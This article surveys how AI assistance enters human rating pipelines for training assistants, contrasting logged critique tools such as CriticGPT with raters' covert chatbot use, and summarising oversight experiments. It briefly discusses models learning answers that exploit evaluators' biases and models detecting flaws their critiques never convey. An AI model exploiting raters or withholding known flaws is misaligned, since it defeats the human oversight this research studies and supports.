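# Sanctioned AI assistance to human raters and covert chatbot use by annotators

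## Human ratings and the ways AI enters them

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called raters, to judge what the assistants write. They are also called "annotators" or "labellers" in some of the literature. A rater reads one answer from a large language model (LLM), or two side by side, gives a score or a preference, and often adds a sentence of explanation. Developers use these judgements to train models and to measure how good a model is. The pipeline is the whole process of collecting, checking and using the ratings.

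AI can enter a rater's work in two ways. The people who run the pipeline may provide it, for instance as a program that points out possible errors in an answer, and log which ratings it was used for. Or a rater may use a chatbot without telling anyone, which can produce a rating that looks identical to one made with the provided tool.

### From one rating to a trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. A rater sees a conversation and two replies to its last message, written by different models. She rates the pair on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so she has to favor one reply or declare neither valid. She justifies her choice in 10 to 50 words of English. Two to four other people rate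 the same pair independently.

Suppose she gives −2 and the others give −2, −1 and +2. NVIDIA keeps the three scores that are closest to each other, so it drops the +2. If those three had still differed by more than two points, NVIDIA would have discarded the pair. The dataset records their average, rounded to −2, as the preference.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which is a model that predicts human ratings. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project of the company Skywork AI, use the Bradley–Terry form, which they call the dominant choice in open work. The reward model gives each reply *y* to a conversation *x* a number *r(x, y)*, and the difference between two such numbers fixes the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

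P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r(x, A)* − *r(x, B)*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferences raters expressed become probable. The reward model can then score replies that no person has read.

Developers use human ratings to train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the basic sequence: people rank outputs, designers aggregate the rankings and fit a reward model to the result, and reinforcement learning changes the assistant so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, so the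 ratings matter just as much. At each stage, designers choose whom to recruit, how to word the instructions and how to validate the answers. Coyne argues that the right choices depend on what a rating is supposed to represent.

Some ratings are kept out of training and used as the reference for evaluation. Liu and colleagues set aside the pairs that people had verified as a "gold" set, and picked the version of their reward model that was most accurate on it. A mistaken training label has only a small effect because it is one of many thousands, but a mistake in the reference can make a correct model look wrong and an incorrect one look right.

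### Why raters need help

The formula above refers only to what raters preferred, not to whether a reply is good. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, the reward model will give high scores to replies that contain it, and reinforcement learning will push the assistant towards them. The OpenAI study *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that, without careful checking, a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed in ways that exploit human biases.

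Human raters make many mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check the factual accuracy of sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, using web search but no AI help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI model with a search engine reached 87.7% on the same 1,918 sentences. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found lower accuracy on a broader set of tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe plans, where committees of three unassisted raters got 62.5% of items right. That figure is not typical of human accuracy, since Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models do badly and people make mistakes too. But developers most want a reliable human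 check on items of this sort.

Raters also have more to read. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation a rater reads before judging the replies averages 2,638 characters, up from 711 in NVIDIA's previous dataset. Liu and colleagues found that some mathematics and coding problems were beyond their raters' expertise, and concluded that, short of paying for experts, LLMs with tools were the only practical way to label them.

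Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can give useful feedback on outputs that are too difficult for them to judge unaided, and for the methods proposed to solve it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, lists several of these methods, including debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean oversight of a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem.

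Most of the proposals rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. In an arithmetic example from Saunders and colleagues, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. Finding the mistake requires redoing the sum, but someone who is told that the second digit should be a 4 only has to check one column and the carry into it. The same holds for prose. In another of their examples, a model summarises the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom. A reader given a short critique (a comment that points to a specific flaw) saying that the kingdom is in a video game can confirm this from the name Minecraft in the text.

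The plan is to train a helper on a task that people can still evaluate, such as writing critiques, and then let it help them evaluate a task that they can't. Saunders and colleagues say explicitly that this assumes judging the help is easier than judging the original answer. That assumption looks safe when a critique points out a wrong digit, but less safe when it cites a fact the rater can't check.

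### Replacing, assisting and checking

AI help for raters is only one of three jobs that AI does around human ratings.

AI can replace the rater, in which case it is called an AI judge. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a model that writes research plans. The judge was a frozen copy of that model from before training. It checked each plan against a list of requirements that was drawn from a published paper and hidden from the plan-writing model, and the share of requirements met formed part of the reward. Human experts took part only in the final evaluation, where they spent 225 hours. That evaluation also compared AI judges with the experts, and the choice of judge evidently matters a lot. When choosing the better of two plans overall, GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts 75.3% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet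 50.0% of the time, each with a margin of about ten points either way.

An AI rater can replace people on some items and not others. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI rater's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so combining them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a little better than the AI alone. Cost favours fuller replacement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to an economic shift towards training on AI feedback, and argues that even human approval is a safe training signal only if someone audits it against an independent measure of oversight quality.

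AI can also assist the rater, who still makes the decision. It may find sources, quote evidence, write critiques or break a task into parts. It may also state a verdict, in which case whether it assists or replaces the rater depends on what the rater does next.

Finally, AI can check existing ratings. Liu and colleagues treated public preference data, including pairs that people had originally labelled, as unverified, and had a group of LLMs label selected pairs again. Their pipeline used AI for all three jobs. LLMs drafted instructions for each item and answered raters' queries, produced most of the training labels on their own, and, together with reward models, decided which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, while the final training set contained 26 million.

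Developers who know what an AI system did on each item can take that into account when they use the results. When a rater secretly copies a chatbot's verdict, the dataset records the AI's judgment as a person's, and developers don't know to treat it differently.

### Four questions about any piece of help

Similar-sounding projects can have opposite rules on whether raters may use AI. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the web but prohibited LLM tools, and the two contractors that managed the raters, Scale AI and Translated, took steps to prevent the use of these tools. Liu and colleagues let raters consult a long list of named chatbots and banned only full reliance on them. Both describe the result as human annotation. When the instructions don't mention AI help, it makes sense to count it as not permitted, since nobody in charge decided to allow it.

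AI help counts as recorded only if the data show what help the rater had for each rating. Knowing that some raters use chatbots is not enough. The simplest way to create such a record is to give each group of raters a set kind of help, as in the experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). One group of crowdworkers labelled texts without assistance, another saw LLM-written suggestions, and a third saw such suggestions with a notice that they came from an AI. Anyone using the data later can tell from a worker's group what that worker saw.

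Researchers who give raters an AI tool can choose the tool and what it shows. Jain and colleagues varied what raters saw across ten experiments, adding or withholding search results, quoted evidence, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, hoping to make them less likely to defer to the model's favourite. A rater who uses a chatbot privately makes all these choices herself, usually without realising it, as when she types "which of these is better?" and gets a verdict first.

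Measuring the effect of AI assistance on ratings requires comparison ratings made without it and correct answers that don't come from the same assistant. The results also need to be broken down, because an average can hide opposite effects. With the three candidate answers, the committees of Shi and colleagues scored 61.7% overall, almost the same as the 62.5% without help. But on the questions that the AI model itself got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a loss hidden in the overall figure by a gain on the questions that the model got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons and do not establish that the assistance caused the change.

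Sanctioned assistance is AI help that the pipeline's designers permit and either supply or specify, and that leaves a record of which ratings received it. Help that meets these conditions is sanctioned even if the designers never measure its effect on the ratings.

Covert assistance is AI help that a rater uses without the knowledge of the people running the pipeline, whether or not a rule forbids it. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, warn against equating LLM use with cheating, and a rater who has no instructions about AI use may see no reason to report it. Even well-meaning raters have an economic incentive to use AI this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models rating as a moral-hazard problem, in which the company cannot directly observe the quality of a rating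 and the rater has to supply the effort. A chatbot reduces that effort, and the company sees only the finished rating.

### When permission and records come apart

Permitted AI use is usually recorded, but permitted use without a record and recorded use without permission are both common enough to need their own categories.

Researchers studying oversight normally permit AI help and record its use. Saunders and colleagues gave model-written critiques to some raters but not others, and tracked which of the raters' final criticisms came from the model, so they could measure how much the assistance added.

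The published rules of Skywork-Reward-V2 list the chatbots that raters may use and the tasks they may use them for, but mention no log of which labels involved one. Liu and colleagues later relabelled their gold set by several methods and compared the results with the original labels. On objective questions, people without LLM tools matched the originals 81% of the time, and LLMs under human guidance matched them 87% of the time. Liu and colleagues read this as evidence for the combined method. But the original raters were free to consult LLMs, so part of that advantage may reflect similarity to LLM-assisted labels rather than greater accuracy. With a record of LLM use for each label, one could repeat the comparison on only the labels that raters made without LLMs.

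Detection can produce a record of AI help even when that help is forbidden. Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts, which is a writing task rather than a rating task but goes to the same kind of worker. They told some of them directly not to use an LLM, then looked for strong evidence of use, such as leftovers of the ChatGPT web page in the pasted text or an implausibly short working time. Among the workers who received the direct request and faced no technical obstacle, 7.1% left such evidence. This method can miss workers who hid their use carefully, and it doesn't record what they asked the chatbot or what it replied.

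The remaining kind of help is neither permitted nor recorded. A rater on the NVIDIA project who ignored the ban, read a chatbot's opinion on her phone and typed −2 by hand would leave no trace in the data. When Veselovsky and colleagues surveyed their workers afterwards, 31 of the 689 whom their checks had not flagged said they had used an LLM. Others may have used one without saying so, since only 11 of the 31 flagged workers admitted it.

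### Three hard cases

A Korean rater on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference might read two replies in Korean, decide on −2 unaided, and then have to justify the score in English. She might write the justification in Korean and paste in a machine translation, or write it in clumsy English and run a grammar checker over it. The guidelines forbid copying any AI-generated content. Veselovsky and colleagues ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as "synthetic", but a yes-or-no answer doesn't fit this whole submission, because she chose the score herself and a machine supplied some of the wording. If she tells nobody, the help with the wording is covert. Whether it does harm depends on how the data is used. The wording doesn't affect a reward model trained only on the scores, but a model trained to write explanations from it would learn the machine translator's English.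 If she had also translated the two replies before reading them, her score would be in question too, because she would have judged the translator's fluency along with the model's. The definitions therefore have to apply to each part of a rating separately.

Chatbot use that managers tolerate but nobody logs is harder to classify, because several organizations can share a pipeline and not all of them may know about it. NVIDIA, for example, wrote the guidelines, while two outside companies managed the raters. If a team leader at such a company knows that her raters use a chatbot but says nothing because the work arrives on time, the raters feel they have permission. The developer who receives the data doesn't know, so for training and evaluation the help is covert. If the developer also knows and doesn't mind, the help is permitted in practice but still not sanctioned. No one specified the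 tool or can identify the ratings it influenced, so anyone analysing the data is little better off.

In the last case, the designers supply a critique, log that it appeared on the screen, and have measured its average effect in a trial, but the rater clicks "agree" without reading it. This meets the formal definition of sanctioned assistance, yet the judgement recorded under the rater's name is the AI's. The log makes matters slightly worse because it suggests a collaboration that did not happen. Ordinary attempts to save time can lead to something similar. Liu and colleagues, for this reason, had LLMs mark responses as correct or incorrect in batches before raters saw them, though raters still read each response "in general". They also report that a pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Ten seconds may be plenty for a short and obvious pair, but a time stamp cannot show whether the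 rater spent them thinking. Logs only show what raters were given. To learn whether raters used it with any judgement, designers would need a further check, such as inserting a critique they know to be wrong and seeing who accepts it.

These cases also show why comparing a laboratory's critique tool with a rater's secret chatbot is less informative than it seems. In a typical experiment, the critique tool is permitted, recorded, measured and chosen by the designers, while the secret chatbot is none of these. If the tool improves ratings and the chatbot worsens them, any one of these four differences, or several together, could be responsible.

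## Critiques built to help raters find flaws

A critic model is a language model that writes critiques for raters to read while they judge an answer. It is a clear case of sanctioned assistance, because the people running the pipeline choose the model, decide what raters see and can withhold the critiques from some raters for comparison. Three experiments from 2022 to 2024 shaped this line of research. OpenAI ran two, on critics for summaries and for code, and Anthropic ran the third, in which people questioned a chatbot freely. The models they tested are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a current critic would help, but the methods for telling good help from bad remain more relevant.

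### Training a critic

Saunders and colleagues built their critic in three rounds. In the first, OpenAI's raters read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, then wrote and answered questions that each asked for a summary of one aspect of it. A model learned to imitate the answers. In the second, raters criticised the model's answers. They put one flaw in each critique, started with the most serious, and graded each flaw from minor to critical. After training on these critiques, the model could write both critiques and answers. In the third, it wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and raters marked the helpful ones. The final training set for this task held about 15,000 human-written critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

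The judgements of helpfulness provide a way to rank critiques. The model takes a critique as input, together with the question whether it is valid and helpful, and assigns a probability to "yes" and another to "no". The critique's helpfulness score is

Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no)).

Raters need some such ranking because the model produces a critique on request even when the answer is perfect.

A critic trained by imitation is unlikely to write anything that no rater would have written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that commented on code written by ChatGPT. Raters compared several critiques of the same code, and the training was otherwise much like ChatGPT's own. The raters are the weak point of this method, because someone who has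 overlooked a bug in the code won't notice that a critique overlooked it too.

OpenAI had raters plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Each rater edited a piece of code to introduce a subtle error, then wrote an explanation as if she had found the error in a colleague's work. She also ran an existing critic on the altered code, aiming for an error that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. Then she compared four critiques of the code, three by models and one drawn from her own explanation. Since she knew where the bug was, she could see which critiques had found it.

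Raters agreed with each other far more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The planted bugs also seem to have mattered for training, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, in which GPT-4 replaced the human graders. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements about unaltered code produced a poor reward model.

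### Known flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues had already used planted flaws as a test in their 2022 study. For each question, they collected three answers: one from their model, one from a person answering honestly, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. The hidden flaw was supposed to be serious but slow to find. Six raters who had not seen the passage before each criticised one answer, so that every answer had one rater with help and one without. Because assisted and unassisted raters worked on the same answers, easier answers can't explain a difference between the two groups.

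Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques by the model, with duplicates removed. The critiques appeared in order of helpfulness score, with the score next to each. Clicking a critique copied it into the rater's own list, where she could edit it, and recorded that she had adopted it. Most criticisms in the assisted conditions were adopted from the model, and raters edited only 15.3% of those.

Unassisted raters found something to criticise in the model's own answers in 54% of cases, compared with 78% for assisted raters. With assistance, the average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 5.6 to 4.9, a large shift for any dataset that mixes assisted and unassisted ratings without labelling them.

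Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since reading eight complaints about an answer may make anyone think less of it, whether or not the complaints are right. The misleading answers helped settle this because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Assisted raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time and unassisted raters 27%, each with a margin of about five points. The writers also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. Of all criticisms, 71% were valid with assistance and 73% without. That share should have dropped if raters had been adopting whatever the model offered, but it barely changed while the number of criticisms grew. The average number of valid criticisms per answer therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

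With the critiques, the number of minor flaws raters found increased more than the number of major or critical ones, and complaints that a summary had left something out increased more than complaints that it was inaccurate. The number of valid criticisms that Saunders and colleagues count as new rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per answer, which is within the margin of error. Part of the critic's advantage may also have come from receiving the full passage every time, whereas raters were told to read only as much of the long passages as they needed.

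Raters found more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per answer without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and they took about six minutes in every case. Adding quotations from the passage to support each critique saved a little under a minute but didn't help raters find more flaws. Highlighting the words that the critique and the passage had in common saved almost as much time.

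Saunders and colleagues' result shows that a rater can take most of her criticisms from a machine without lowering the share that are valid. They point out that their task was not very hard. People needed at most about ten minutes for it, so the result doesn't show that critics help on answers that raters can't judge at all.

### Real bugs and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on more realistic material, with nearly all the code coming from the pipeline that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They used two kinds of bug. The first were bugs that people had made up and inserted into the code, which were harder to find and more severe on average. The second were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had already caught. These were natural, but easier to find, since someone had found each of them once.

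For comparison, raters with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote critiques of the same code. They could run it and look things up, and they spent a median of fifty minutes on each example. Other raters then graded the critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. These graders had a description of the known bug and judged separately whether each critique mentioned it, missed other serious problems, contained a nitpick, or contained an invented problem, and how good the critique was overall. Without separate judgments, it would be hard to compare a critique with one real bug and one invented bug to one with two harmless nitpicks.

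Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs. On planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time, and the models also caught substantially more of the bugs than people did. This gap between natural and planted bugs is probably due in part to CriticGPT's training, which relied mainly on planted bugs. Without a search step added later, CriticGPT tended to miss kinds of bugs that were rarely planted. McAleese and colleagues also say that some programmers could surely outperform the models. The human critiques came from a representative group of ChatGPT's raters, who made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the code libraries involved.

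In one published example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that this was insecure. It was right, because a file in a different folder called /safedir-old would pass the check. But the same critique also complained that the function opened files only for reading, and warned vaguely that this might create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues say the critique overstated the other issues. A rater who accepts all of it marks the code down for one real problem and at least one exaggerated one.

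Critics that catch more bugs also tend to invent more. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include any particular bug, and also more likely to include something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance with a search procedure. It forces the critic to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, generates four versions of the continuation, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and continues from those. Four rounds produce 28 candidate critiques. The procedure then picks the one with the highest value of

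reward model score + *b* × number of quoted passages,

where *b* is a number that the designers set. A larger *b* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more spurious ones.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for collecting training data. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive. The best setting presumably also depends on the raters, because an invented bug does much more damage if the rater doesn't check it.

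In the condition that teamed people with CriticGPT, a rater started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments. Raters often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often rewrote them or added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than those of people working alone. The teams had no advantage over CriticGPT in overall preference. Raters chose the team's critique over a human one in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's own over a human one in 63%, with overlapping margins of error.

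The deletions are also worth recording because a rater who regularly removes false comments and keeps true ones must have examined them. A log of what appeared on her screen can't show that she did.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

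The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers that no critic had filtered. Because the two groups of answers differ, these figures don't show that critiques help people find four times as many problems.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an unassisted second rater would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, or 6%, and the critic flags 250 answers that include all 60. A reviewer who ignored the critiques would still mark down 60 of the 250, or 24%. The entire increase would come from choosing which answers to review. It is equally possible that the critic flagged answers almost at random and that the critiques alerted reviewers to flaws they would have missed. Reviewers may also have believed some critiques that were wrong, since there was no planted flaw to check them against.

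Separating these explanations would require some reviewers to judge the flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The difference between their results and the 24% would be the effect of reading a critique, and the difference between their results and the 6% would be the effect of selection. Some selection effect is likely, because McAleese and colleagues report that they found more problems when they prioritised answers whose critiques had high reward model scores. A company with too few raters to check everything twice would benefit from a program that could pick out the answers most worth rechecking, even if nobody read its comments. But a selection effect wouldn't show that critiques improve a rater's judgement.

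### Choosing between two answers

Raters usually have to say which of two answers is better, as in the NVIDIA project, and finding flaws is only part of that work. Both OpenAI teams tried to help raters directly with comparisons, but neither had much success.

Before switching to criticism tasks, Saunders and colleagues used comparison tasks to test whether one rater with critiques would come closer to the combined verdict of five raters without them. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance. Raters did work faster, but measuring any effect took so much labelling that the team abandoned the task. The five-person verdict was also an awkward standard, because if all five had missed a flaw, an assisted rater who noticed it and changed her choice would have been counted as wrong.

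McAleese and colleagues had a better standard, since programming competitions come with tests that a solution either passes or fails. They collected pairs of solutions to hard problems, one correct and one incorrect, and gave raters 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Giving raters critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. They think this was probably because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critic, an early version without the search procedure, had only one attempt at each critique.

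Neither result proves that critics can't help with comparisons, as one team stopped early and the other used a weak critic on very hard problems. Still, there is reason to expect smaller gains on comparisons, because the rater has to weigh flaws as well as find them. If a critic points out one more flaw in each answer, the rater may be no closer to deciding which answer is better.

### Recognising a flaw and putting it into words

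A critic can only help with problems it can describe. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure whether models also detect problems that their critiques don't mention.

When a model writes two answers to the same question, there are two ways to choose between them. The model can estimate how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, without explaining its estimates, and the answer with the lower estimate is kept. Or the model can write a critique of each answer, and a person judges how valid and serious each critique is and keeps the answer that seems less flawed. If the first method leads to better answers over repeated choices, the model can distinguish good answers from bad in ways that its critiques don't convey to the person. Saunders and colleagues call this difference in answer quality the gap between discrimination and critique.

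For summaries, the gap was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest models to the largest. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and a reading test. A negative gap can arise because a person checks the critiques, so the model can guess wildly and the person can discard the wrong guesses and benefit from the right ones. The positive gap for summaries may also have a mundane explanation. Some people write worse summaries than others, and a model could learn to recognise their style and mark their summaries down without identifying any flaw in the text. Most people can similarly tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to explain exactly how.

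The gap limits how much critiques can help training. If the critic can't express what is wrong with a bad answer, an assisted rater may approve it just as an unassisted one would, and everyone may be more confident in the answer because the rater had help.

McAleese and colleagues later trained models to classify code as tampered with or not, then looked at the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critic models still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. A classifier's verdict therefore doesn't limit what a critique can convey, since asking a model for specific complaints can turn up errors that a yes-or-no question misses. They left how to properly measure the gap between classification and critique to later work.

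### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

A rater who secretly uses a chatbot types in her own questions and decides what to believe, rather than getting a tested list of critiques. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied this way of working at Anthropic, with the participants' full knowledge, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their study is therefore the closest sanctioned counterpart of covert use.

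Their experiment follows a design called "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It needs a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get good results from the model without expert help, and the experts, or an answer key, are used only for grading. The ordinary people are then in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system more knowledgeable than any expert, except that someone can check their results.

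Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. QuALITY is a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words, and Bowman and colleagues allowed only five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot and another 100 without it.

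| Average accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people using the chatbot, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or people without a time limit, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the chatbot, people were 18 points more accurate on MMLU and 28 points more accurate on QuALITY than they were unaided, and about ten points more accurate than the chatbot alone on both. They asked it for definitions and facts before asking about the question, asked whether each answer choice was true or false separately, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. An average MMLU conversation lasted almost eleven turns, with two restarts. For the QuALITY stories, the most useful technique was to ask for a quotation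 and search for it in the text, which revealed when the chatbot had made something up.

The experiment had only ten participants, five for each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each task because both had beaten the chatbot without help and so didn't fit the design. They thought these two were simply very good at trivia and speed-reading, though they couldn't entirely rule out cheating. Leaving them out was reasonable for testing sandwiching, but it removed the people for whom a chatbot was most likely to be useless or harmful.

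Confidence rose along with accuracy, and on the exam questions it rose faster. Average stated confidence there went from 54% to 80%, while accuracy went from 57% to 75%. The calibration error, which is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, doubled from 6 to 12 points. Even when the group's weighted vote gave an answer near-certainty, that answer was right only 81% of the time. On the timed reading task, however, the calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. Participants could check the chatbot's claims against the story, but they had no outside source for the exam questions and sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

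These participants had several things that covert users lack. Their instructions warned that someone who just copied the chatbot's answers would get less than three quarters right, and recommended ways to test the chatbot. They also learned the correct answer after every question, though this seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the task to the second. The experimenters could see every conversation and compare assisted with unassisted work. Nobody can do this for a rater who uses a chatbot privately, even if she asks it the same questions.

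### Later tests with people

The gain in the Anthropic experiment may have required little skill at judging a chatbot. Participants could have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest, which would beat either alone if they and the chatbot could answer different questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to be right on MMLU when the conversation lasted more than one turn, which fits this explanation. The same was true in a replication. The pattern isn't conclusive, because people may ask more when a question is hard. But if this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as chatbots improve and there are fewer questions that only people can answer.

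Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people had little knowledge to contribute, in law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions and then discussed them with a chatbot, whose direct answers were right on exactly three of the four. All participants received the questioning techniques from the Anthropic study as advice. Their accuracy rose from 55%, little better than guessing, to 71% after the conversation, but remained below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every direct answer.

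Some participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it improved accuracy on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the direct answer had been wrong. The chatbot gave the correct answer during the conversation in 20 of these, and in 40 the participant noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions would not work with a chatbot that is consistently wrong.

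A second study gave people more time and better sources. It paid 106 freelancers to work on 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research for each. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also saw a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list resembles a critique, but it suggests where to look instead of identifying what is wrong. Experts found that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a layperson in the right direction. Even so, those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Good leads were evidently not enough, perhaps because often fewer than half of the points on a list were useful. GPT-4 labelled its points by priority, but a model that gets an answer wrong may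 also misjudge which points matter.

This study also kept a better record of how people worked than most annotation projects do. Participants recorded their screens during their research, which let the study team see what they did. The instructions forbade ChatGPT and similar tools, although the study supplied AI help of its own.

These results are less encouraging than the earlier ones, but they don't contradict them. Saunders and colleagues measured how many flaws people found, and people found more when they had more critiques. Recchia and colleagues measured whether people decided correctly when the model was right most of the time, so rejecting its answer was usually a mistake. In a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, committees that saw three candidate answers instead of critiques showed no overall gain either. Help has to produce better decisions than simply agreeing with the model would,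 which is hard when the model is right three times out of four.

Other recent work deals with the quality of critiques. Experts marked the errors in *FindTheFlaws*, so researchers can use it to check whether a critic finds the same ones. This extends the use of known flaws to reasoning that ordinary raters couldn't assess. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) addresses critiques that are too difficult to check. Its experiments, with both people and AI systems, support the idea that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that criticising that second critique is easier still. If so, a rater who can't tell whether CriticGPT has invented a bug might still be able to judge a short objection to its claim.

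### Whether assisted ratings train better models

Laboratories build critics for raters in order to train better assistants, but none of the three early experiments tested whether the assistants improve. Saunders and colleagues name training on assisted ratings as a next step, and Bowman and colleagues didn't use their participants' answers to retrain the chatbot. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test, comparing models trained with and without critiques for the raters, was too expensive. They assumed that if raters catch more bugs, the resulting model will write better code.

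They also say the assumption might fail because a critic may remove some human biases and add new ones. Suppose that CriticGPT flags missing error handling whether or not it matters, and that raters usually go along with this. Each rating might be a little more accurate, because the critic also finds real bugs, but hundreds of raters would now share the same mistake. Mistakes that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but the reward model would learn this shared one as if it were a real human preference, and reinforcement learning would then produce code full of unnecessary error handling.

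A proper test would start from one model and one set of prompts, collect two sets of ratings at the same cost, one with the critic and one without, and train an assistant on each. The evaluation would have to exclude the critic, or it would favor the assistant that had learned the critic's tendencies. For code, it could use hidden test suites and reviews by experienced programmers who had never seen the critic's comments.

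## When approved assistance misleads raters

A company can permit an AI assistant, log every use of it, and still get worse ratings than people would have given on their own. CriticGPT's invented bugs were a mild case because a rater could delete the false comments and keep the true ones. The risk is greater when the assistant gives a verdict on the whole item, because the rater can finish the task just by agreeing.

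Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when the rater would have done better to use their own judgement or check the advice. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that was right. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance by testing whether assisted raters made more errors than unassisted raters on items the AI got wrong. This comparison is needed because people also get hard items wrong when no AI has misled them. They measured under-reliance by counting the errors that assisted raters made on items the AI got right.

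Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This becomes difficult once the AI is good. Shi and colleagues describe assisted raters with two numbers: *q*₁, their accuracy on items the AI gets right, and *q*₀, their accuracy on items it gets wrong. If the AI is right on a share *a* of all items, the raters' overall accuracy is

*a* · *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *q*₀.

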